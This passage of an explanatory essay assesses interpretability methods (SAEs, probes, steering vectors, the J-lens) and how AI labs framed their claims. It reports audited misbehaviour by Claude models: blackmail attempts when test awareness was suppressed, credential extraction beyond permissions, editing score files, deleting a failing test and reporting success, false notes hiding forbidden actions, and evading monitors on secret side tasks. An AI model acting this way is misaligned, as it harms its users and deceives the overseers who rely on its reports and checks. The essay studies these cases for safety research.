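How well SAEs compare with simpler methods depends on how much effort researchers put into the simpler methods. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that read the whole prompt and not just its last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that reading the whole prompt raised the share of datasets on which SAEs won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when they let an ordinary probe read the whole prompt too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted SAEs to win, and that they repeatedly believed promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

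They accept that classification is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a list of the model's true features, if one exists, might give a probe only a small advantage.

### AxBench

Golden Gate Claude made steering the best-known use of SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of getting a model to bring up a concept, and also tested how well each method detects the concept in text. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, all taken from the labels of published SAE features, so each concept was supposed to have a feature.

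A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero. An answer that talks about the bridge and ignores the question therefore scores zero.

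| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

"Difference in means" is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

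Prompting was by far the best method for steering, which is unsurprising because developers had trained the models to follow instructions. SAEs also did worse than a simple subtraction of averages, which reflects more poorly on them.

The detection scores suggest that the labels caused much of the SAEs' poor performance. When Wu and colleagues chose each SAE feature using 144 labelled examples instead of its published label, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to difference in means. They attribute the poor results partly to the limits of automatic labelling. But a classifier that used only word counts from the text, and nothing from inside the model, scored 0.914. Choosing features with the labelled examples also did not improve steering.

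Linear probes had the same weakness to a greater degree. They were nearly the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. A direction that detects a concept well may be poor for changing the model's behavior, so a probe that beats an SAE at detection hasn't necessarily found the concept the model uses.

### Steering with one pair of prompts

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its opening example from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model misbehaved 0% of the time. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

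Anthropic's researchers tried to remove that recognition. As Nanda describes the method, they took the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted one from the other:

v = activation (test) − activation (real user)

They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations while rerunning the safety tests. The misbehaviour rate rose to roughly 8%. According to DeepMind, this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts, was the best method they had, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of effort to find cleaner directions.

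The example is good evidence that a crude tool can be useful to people with a very incomplete understanding of the model. It is weaker evidence about what the vector represents because, as with the invented French detector, subtracting it might cause misbehaviour in some other way. DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. So 8% isn't necessarily the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed the situation was real. The post says both that the vector "partially" mitigated the problem, which is the safer wording, and that interpretability researchers were able to fix it.

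### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all of these tests, the researchers knew the concept in advance. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explains most of the negative results. Unlike a probe, an SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can search that list for ones that predict the outcome of interest.

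Their main example is a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged with each one, and turned those features' labels into hypotheses about engagement. These hypotheses passed statistical tests more often than those from methods such as prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Another group used SAEs to compare two versions of a model and found a difference that few people would have thought to test for: the larger version was better at archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would".

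Bad feature labels do less harm in this kind of work. After using an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the feature.

A discovery about headlines doesn't show that the SAE has described how a language model computes anything. Claude Haiku's rhyming is a better example, because Anthropic's researchers used the features to find a mechanism they hadn't expected.

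Both negative probing studies also contain small discoveries. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions, and correcting this before the main comparison also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical text that seemed not to match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When they inspected the labels, many looked wrong.

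In the grammar case, the researchers later got the same result from an ordinary probe, and they could also reproduce a similar finding about punctuation in AI-written text, so the SAE wasn't strictly necessary. It is less clear that anyone would have looked for these results without it, since the researchers already knew what to look for when they built the alternative.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

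An audit for hidden behaviour is a fairer test of discovery, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

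The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations, by having another language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as raw text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Some other tools that read or change activations, including activation oracles, helped on the easier targets. Such tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing.

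This is a problem for a simple division between known and unknown concepts, since SAEs should have done well here if they are good at discovery. The investigator may be partly at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence and still not help, because the investigator used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. People or stronger models might do better. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks where SAEs have been useful, and natural language autoencoders helped auditors somewhat in Anthropic's own test.

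### Better ways to choose a feature

Other results from 2026 narrow the negative findings on steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Under AxBench's scoring, features matched to tags from several of the forums steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA. Random features with their published labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported. A selection step that favoured features with a strong effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen mainly because they responded to a topic could also make the model write about it.

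The paper's full title says that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", but prompting still performed better. The method starts from the features and finds concepts to suit them, so someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that the SAE has no good feature for it. The study shows that some SAE features are much better than AxBench suggested, but it doesn't show how often a user could find the one they want.

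Choosing features by label is unreliable even when several seem right. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May, describe two features that respond to the word "green". When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second feature concerned web colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

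They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 when given the usual descriptions. Adding a list of the later features that each feature influences improved the score to 0.355. This is a small improvement on a small test, but it suggests that some steering failures come from picking the wrong feature.

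In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), SAE features beat ordinary embeddings (dense lists of numbers) at matching mathematical statements written in different formal proof languages. They led by 0.03 to 0.30 on the paper's score. Results for computer code were mixed, and plain string comparison beat the SAE features in all seven programming languages.

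### What losing to a baseline shows

A feature can be real, and a circuit can operate as described, even if neither is the best tool for any task. The comparisons also give the baselines some help, because a linear probe learns from labelled examples of the concept being tested and prompting uses a skill that developers deliberately trained into the model. An SAE, which learns without labels, could describe part of a model accurately and still lose to both.

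Broader claims are harder to defend. A laboratory that says SAEs have extracted a model's concepts has to explain why a linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly while the SAE features could not match it. Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Even so, an auditor who searched the features for one would end up with a worse detector than a simple probe, and that matters more to an auditor than whether the SAE is at fault.

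Controlling a model with an SAE is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own units. Golden Gate Claude was impressive partly because such precise control seemed to require knowing how the model represents the bridge, but Wu and colleagues subtracted one average activation from another and got better control, on average, than with SAEs. The success of simpler methods is weak evidence of understanding too. The vector from one pair of prompts worked better on Sonnet 4.5 than anything more elaborate, and nobody needed to know how the model recognises a test in order to use it.

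## From interpretability results to claims about safety

AI safety is the motive for many interpretability studies, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026. A method that loses to a linear probe on a benchmark could still help to make models safer, and announcements often suggest that interpretability will do much more than help. The argument they imply runs roughly as follows:

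1. Researchers can already read some of a model's internal concepts.
2. The methods will scale to more capable models.
3. If a model has dangerous intentions, they will be among the things researchers can read.
4. Researchers will therefore be able to verify that a model is safe.

The first premise is true for some concepts on some inputs, but the second and third are much less certain. Even if all three were true, researchers would still have to recognise which intentions are dangerous, and a model can do harm without intending to.

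### Microscopes, MRI scans and the 2027 goal

In March 2025, Anthropic compared its circuit-tracing tools to a microscope. This was a fairly modest comparison, since a microscope isn't expected to establish that a patient is healthy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a bolder one in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, dated 24 April 2025. He described the aim as something like an MRI scan "that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Developers would scan a model for a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power, use further training to correct what they found, and scan it again.

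Doctors trust MRI scans because they have compared many of them with what surgeons and pathologists later found. Researchers have no similar record for checking interpretability findings about a language model's intentions, except in models where they deliberately introduced a problem.

The essay contains a goal and a forecast that are easy to confuse. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Neither is a promise to prove a model safe, because a tool that reliably detects most problems still misses some. The headline of a news report by Gülen (2025), *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, overstated the 2027 goal, though the article described it correctly.

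The deadline has not passed as of early December 2026, whether "by 2027" means the start of that year or the end. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, doesn't mention the 2027 goal. In an update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic said that interpretability has become an important part of how it assesses alignment, and that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes on new models) include interpretability evidence. In the same update, it retired "in its current form" a broader alignment goal that had a target date of 1 October 2026. That goal also covered work such as red-teaming and checks on training data, so retiring it doesn't mean the company has dropped the 2027 goal.

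Regular use doesn't show that the tools reliably detect most problems, either. Measuring that requires knowing how many problems there are to find, which so far is possible only when the problems are planted. In Anthropic's own test, auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and no access to the training data found the planted motive at most 15% of the time. In AuditBench, the most useful tool didn't read activations. Stronger investigators might do much better with the same tools, but these results fall far short of reliably detecting most problems.

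### Listing every feature

One idea from around 2022 was to list all of a network's features and check each one. If the list were complete and nothing on it looked like deception, researchers could conclude that the network doesn't deceive. This is appealing because it reduces a claim about everything the network might do to a finite search.

The search is nowhere near its end. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten of a billion features are dangerous and that researchers have found a random 3% of the total. The chance that they have found at least one of the ten is

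1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

The real chance is probably lower, because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to learn common concepts first, and a dangerous intention may be rare. A bigger SAE would find more features, but it might not remove the nonlinear part of the reconstruction error. A second training run would also produce a partly different list of features.

Even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't settle whether the model is safe. A model needs a concept of deception to summarise a fraud trial or write a thriller, so finding a deception feature doesn't show that the model deceives. A harmful plan could also consist of harmless parts, such as a file, an address and the act of sending. Amodei raises a similar doubt about what researchers would do with the list, writing "suppose, even, that we know all of them" and then "So what?" He answers with a practical example, an exercise at Anthropic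 in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Interpretability methods now run on very large models. In October 2023, Anthropic was applying SAEs to a one-layer transformer, and by 2026 it was using them to audit its most capable models. It is less clear how well the methods explain those models. Amodei wrote that a year earlier nobody could trace the thoughts of a neural network, and that "today we can". The researchers who did the tracing estimated that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025, and Nanda explained the change in a talk that December. One team's change of plan doesn't prove that the ambitious approach will fail, but it is a reason not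 to assume that scaling will eventually succeed.

### What the J-lens showed in audits

The most direct evidence on the third premise comes from Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. The paper's J-lens ranks the words an activation disposes a model to say. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

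The researchers wanted to know whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. They removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

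Anthropic's announcement says only that the altered model threatened blackmail "some of the time" and gives no rate. In the large majority of altered runs, the model still declined and gave ethical reasons. The researchers concluded that recognising the test was only one cause of the good behaviour.

The experiment shows that the lens picked up something relevant to safety and that the model used it. But removing the directions, like subtracting the vector in Anthropic's earlier safety tests of Sonnet 4.5, may have had side effects. Directions such as those for "sham" and "fals" may also help the model judge whether people are being honest, so 7% isn't necessarily the rate at which the model would blackmail a real executive.

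Other readouts came from audits of misbehaviour that the model chose by itself. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some code and couldn't, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text contained any word about deception. In another case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and the readout showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values. An auditor could have caught both cases by reading what the model did. The lens adds evidence that the model represented the result as fake, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

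The readout sometimes explains otherwise puzzling behaviour. An auditing program gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention the results and reported made-up research progress. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the false results, so the model seems to have taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it.

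These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the lens misses a problem. Tests on two models with planted flaws are more systematic. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words like "trick" and "secretly" were common in its readouts and almost absent from those of a clean version. The other had learned to do what flawed reward models rewarded and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts on all three kinds of prompt tested, including neutral ones, but not in those of a clean model. The older logit lens found neither word in the flawed model.

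The clean comparisons make these limited results convincing, but the researchers knew about the flaws when they chose which words to count, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't. There is also some doubt about what the words mean. In the coding model, the deceptive words were already common after it had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on real tasks. The readouts may have reflected an inclination to cheat, or they may have reflected what the model had read.

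### When a label doesn't predict an effect

An audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, shows why researchers can't assume that turning down a dangerous concept will work as intended, even if they have identified it correctly. Anthropic examined early versions that sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed. After some pressure from the user, it searched the system for them and tried to extract them from another program's memory. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed the most drastic step.

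From the label, one might expect more of this feature to mean more risk. The researchers steered the model in both directions on the same transcript:

- When they suppressed the feature, the search for credentials became less common. The model didn't consider it and carried on by ordinary means.
- When they amplified the feature strongly, the search also became less common, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused.
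- In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehaviour more common, until refusals took over at higher strengths.

Suppressing the feature made the model safer here, but so did amplifying it, and nobody could have predicted all three results from the label. Anthropic proposes that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so a little of it makes the idea more available and a lot of it triggers a refusal. This is plausible, but the supporting evidence is thin. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative, but the closest has a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

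Steering a model along emotion directions towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it take destructive actions more often, such as deleting files without being asked, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made these actions less common. The calmer model deliberated less before acting. A developer who relied on the direction's name and added calm as a safety measure would have made the model more likely to take destructive actions.

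The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a steering result from one version of the model may not hold for the next. When the researchers tried to find out why some misbehaviour had increased during that stage, they struggled to trace the increase to particular internal representations. They had some success with a much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour.

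One passage of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* claims more than the detailed analysis supports. It states that features for concealment and manipulation indicated that early versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where the model's text "left this ambiguous". In one of the episodes it covers, a model tried to get around a block on elevated permissions. In the detailed account of what appears to be the same episode, the researchers conclude that the features track the model's attempt to circumvent a check, but not any belief that this was wrong. An activation verbalizer suggested that the model regarded its solution as legitimate.

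### What a clean result is worth

One convincing example is enough to show that a model has a problem. To show that it has none, researchers need to know how often their method would have found a problem if there had been one. Let p be the chance of a hidden problem before the test, d the share of problems that the test detects, and f the share of sound models that set off a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance of a problem is

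p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If a model has a 10% chance of having a problem, and a test wrongly flags 5% of models without one, then passing a test that detects 90% of problems lowers the estimated chance to about 1.2%. Passing a test that detects 15%, the best rate for auditors with an NLA in Anthropic's test, lowers it only to 9%. The detection rate for problems that arise on their own is unknown, because researchers have measured it only on problems they planted.

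Two interpretability methods disagreed about one case in the Mythos Preview audit. The model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. The researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspects that the SAEs were too small to have learned the concept. The verbalizer's descriptions might also have been guesses, since the prompt told the model that most of its reward depended on the failing tests. An auditor who had used only one of the two methods wouldn't have known that they disagreed.

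In the workspace paper, the researchers write that they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, and they do not claim that every sophisticated plan has to appear there. Well-practised behaviour may not use the J-space, and the lens may not clearly show a plan whose main concept has no one-word name. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the lens "an imperfect tool" but is "optimistic about its ability to catch safety issues" that other monitoring might miss. These statements are compatible, because a tool can catch some problems without catching all of them. But a reader of the announcement could easily mistake the optimism for a claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

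The practical danger is that an internal scan that finds nothing might lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, even though the result barely changes the probability that the model is dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. The survey examines whether understanding models makes them safer, and finds it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

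Behavioural tests have the same weakness. Anthropic writes that Sonnet 4.5 "never" attempts blackmail in the email scenario, where the paper reports blackmail in 0 of 180 runs. If the true rate were 1%, 180 runs would still contain no blackmail about 16% of the time (0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16). The intervention also showed that this result depended partly on the model recognising the test.

### One layer among several

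People often cite this weakness as a reason to rely on interpretability. A deceptive model can give testers the answers they hope for, but faking its own internal activity would presumably be harder. Amodei compares behavioural testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the path to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. Nanda now objects that the argument for this holds behavioural tests to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one. Interpretability tools miss some things and misread others, and researchers have no known right answer to measure progress against. Models also seem to have a long tail of messy rules for special cases alongside their tidy mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but can't be sure.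 No one knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to be confident that it contained no deception.

Nanda uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and doubts that any current approach will achieve this for AI far more capable than people. Nanda makes an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI systems working as researchers, which Nanda finds hard to predict. That exception may matter soon, because Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including in AI, as early as the start of 2027.

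Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A probe that takes little compute could screen everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a slower check. If two monitors each miss 20% of incidents and their misses are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), but the second monitor adds nothing if they always miss the same incidents. So an unreliable interpretability tool can be valuable if it tends to fail on different cases from a monitor that reads the model's text.

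Interpretability can also improve other tests, as it did when the researchers removed Sonnet 4.5's recognition of the blackmail test. It can also suggest explanations of strange behaviour, which researchers then check by other means. Nanda is more hopeful about showing that a model is misaligned than about showing that it isn't. The audits of Claude fit this view, since they produced several specific and surprising findings about particular models but nothing that would support a guarantee of safety.

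### The case for more optimism

The best reason to expect more from interpretability is that the main alternative, reading a model's reasoning, may be getting weaker. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and monitoring that reasoning often works. In one Mythos Preview episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, and its written reasoning was enough to show that it was considering how precise it could make its own answer without arousing suspicion.

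In another episode, the model used macros after being told not to, and left a note in its script falsely stating that it hadn't. The verbalizer described this as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written text never mentioned a grader. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws attention to this discrepancy. Anthropic didn't test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model did, though the false note is suspicious either way.

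There is some evidence that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card, Mythos Preview completed a secret side task undetected in about 4% to 5% of attempts on one test, the highest rate of any model tested. The summary attributes this to how little of the side task appeared in the model's written reasoning. The reasoning doesn't seem to contain a hidden code, since models retrained on paraphrases of it solved about as many maths problems as models retrained on the original (roughly 86%), compared with 16% when the reasoning was left empty. It is still readable, but it may leave out things a monitor needs to know. If this trend continues, even a moderately accurate view of a model's internal activity will become more valuable.

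Monitoring a model's internals can be practical too. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a company could run it on many conversations and have people review the ones it flags. False alarms may also be manageable. Anthropic used the verbalizer to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and found signs of it in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common in more serious situations.

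Interpretability can provide some reassurance about safety. Researchers suppressed directions for test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and repeated a large set of automated audits, with unrelated directions as a control. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but remained below the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. These results make it less likely that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. However, the intervention may have removed only part of that awareness, so the results don't show how the model would behave if it fully believed the situation was real.

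The most direct answer to the survey's question is an experiment that used a theory about a model's internals to make the model more honest. The workspace researchers argued that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say if asked should also change how it reasons when nobody asks. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with ethical principles that applied to the task. They trained it only on these reflections, not on better behaviour in the tasks themselves.

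They then tested the model without interruptions. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score when reporting this fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive the user, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the J-lens directions for words like "ethical" and "honestly" raised these scores to 0.22 and 0.23.

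Training a model to write about honesty might make it more honest even if the workspace theory were wrong, so the improvement alone is weak support for the theory. The removal results are stronger support, especially on the first test, where removing the same directions from the untrained model left its score at 0.25. On the second test, the untrained model's score also rose, from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of that effect did not come from the new training. The researchers don't yet know how broadly the method works.

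## How laboratories have qualified and changed their claims

The laboratories published much of the evidence against their own boldest claims. Anthropic's researchers reported that their circuit graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, and OpenAI's reported how much their sparse autoencoder (SAE) worsened GPT-4's predictions. Readers can miss such limits, depending on where the laboratory reports them and whether journalists mention them.

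### Three releases, from title to press report

In May 2024, Anthropic announced a paper about extracting interpretable features under the title *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. People don't usually say they have mapped a place when most of it is blank, but the researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features.

The gap between paper and announcement was similar in March 2025. In the one-sentence summary of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues say only that they investigate Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal mechanisms. The word "thoughts" came from the title of the announcement. This time, though, Anthropic put its main caveats before the examples. It wrote that the method "only captures a fraction of the total computation", that some of the mechanisms might be artefacts of the tools, and that it took a person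 a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

Anthropic is much less careful in the next paragraph, where it writes that transparency into a model's mechanisms "allows us to check whether it's aligned with human values". The claim is in the present tense, but nobody could run that check with graphs that capture only part of the computation on short prompts. A charitable reader could take it as a description of the long-term goal. Further down, Anthropic mentions "the ability to trace Claude's actual internal reasoning", again without stating a limit. A few sentences later, it says that its methods might help to identify worrying thought processes "with future refinement". Readers can therefore quote the announcement in support of either the modest claim or the strong one.

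*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) has the boldest title of the three research papers. Its introduction is more careful, calling representations "workspace-like" if they have five properties, including being available for report and for reasoning.

Anthropic's announcement combined the technical term with everyday language about minds. It described the J-space as "a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying" and said that people can now meaningfully distinguish the decisions Claude made deliberately from those that happened automatically. The experiments don't establish this, since the researchers couldn't yet predict which tasks would need the J-space.

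Axios kept the most important caveat, stating at the start of its second paragraph that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. But it left out the limits of the J-lens, and it paraphrased Anthropic's video as describing "a separate area" that Claude uses to plan. The J-space isn't separate, though calling it a workspace makes that an easy mistake. Other outlets evidently went further, because the explainer *J-Space* opens by saying that "this time the headlines say they found consciousness!"

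The table shows where the main caveats appear. The last column covers Axios's reports on the 2024 and 2026 releases.

| Release | Caveat | Paper | Announcement | Press report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The features are a small subset of the model's concepts | Yes | Near the end | Partly ("portions" of the mind) |
| March 2025 | The method captures a fraction of the computation | Yes | Before the examples | – |
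| March 2025 | The graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of prompts | Yes | No | – |
| July 2026 | The results don't show that Claude has experiences | In the introduction | Near the beginning and near the end | Yes |
| July 2026 | The J-space lacks parts of the brain's workspace | In the introduction | Near the end | No |
| July 2026 | The lens is imperfect and misses some concepts | In the introduction | Near the end | No |

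None of these caveats appears in a title. Titles are usually too short for caveats, but they can make smaller claims, such as "extracting interpretable features".

The only caveat Axios reported in full was the one Anthropic had put near the beginning of its announcement. A laboratory that wants journalists to repeat a caveat would be wise to mention it early, though two reports from one outlet can't establish a rule.

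### Who is responsible for a misleading impression

The case against the laboratories is that far more people see a title or a video than read a limitations section. The July report in Axios fits this complaint, because several of its quotations, including "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us," come from Anthropic's video and the accompanying post on X. Anthropic chose those words for people who would probably never open the paper, so it is responsible for what they suggest on their own.

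The caveats are explicit and the papers define their terms, but a definition helps only the people who read it. Some plain metaphor is unavoidable, because a company can't announce a finding to the public in the paper's own terms, which define the J-space as the set of points that a sparse nonnegative combination of J-lens vectors can express. But the metaphor doesn't have to be a strong one. Anthropic's own comparison with a microscope is as easy to understand as "tracing the thoughts" and much more accurate, because people know that a microscope shows a small part of something.

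A headline announcing that Anthropic had found consciousness would be mostly the fault of whoever wrote it, since Anthropic said in the introduction to its announcement that it had not shown this. But Anthropic could have predicted the mistake, because the word "conscious" appears more than 200 times in the paper, by Axios's count.

### What the invited commentators added

Anthropic also asked outside experts to comment on the workspace paper and published their responses alongside it as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache were enthusiastic, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported a replication with mixed results. A third commentary deals most directly with the paper's wording. It is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could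 be conscious or have moral status.

Butlin and colleagues accept the term "global workspace", but they point out that it could refer to any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Privileged set:** the model can report and reason with some of its representations and not with others.
- **Privileged stream:** those representations also belong together, because shared mechanisms control what enters the stream and how it affects the rest of the model.
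- **Workspace in the full sense:** the stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them, as the neuroscientific theory requires.

They think the paper strongly supports the first claim but offers only suggestive evidence for the second. Some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic, and others because they help with creative writing. If the two groups hardly interacted, the model would have a privileged set but no stream. Finding them all with one lens wouldn't rule this out, because the lens picks out anything with a large effect on future words. The researchers found attention heads that copy J-space information better than other information, but the scores are averages, so each head might carry only fragments of the J-space.

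Butlin and colleagues expect many readers to take the paper as confirming that models contain a cohesive piece of machinery, but they consider the evidence for that incomplete. The title is therefore an overstated claim on its ordinary reading. They nevertheless accept the term and call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has yet produced.

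Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the commentary alongside the paper. Readers could get a second opinion the same day from people who had seen the work in detail. But readers are even less likely to reach a long commentary than a limitations section, so it does little for people who see only the video.

### A shared list of unsolved problems

In early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues from many research groups described the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the paper together on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. The paper sorts the problems into three groups: giving the methods better foundations, working out how to apply them to specific goals, and addressing the social and political questions that the field's work both affects and depends on.

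The review's co-authors included Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic, who also co-wrote the circuit papers that appeared two months later, and Nanda of Google DeepMind. So the people behind some of the best-known results had publicly agreed that the methods weren't good enough yet. "Tracing the thoughts" gave its readers no reason to suspect this. The review is a synthesis, and not every co-author endorsed every statement in it, but it would be unfair to say that the field concealed its problems from other researchers.

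Lindsey and Nanda later each explained why their own team had changed direction.

### Google DeepMind's move to pragmatic work

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems it thinks matter for the safe arrival of AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

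One reason is that models have begun to behave in ways worth investigating directly. Another is that the Google DeepMind team thinks AGI may be fairly close, which leaves less time for research that pays off slowly. The field's record is also a reason. The team sees real but partial progress, all of it from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models", while near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. The team also regrets its long effort to improve SAE reconstruction scores.

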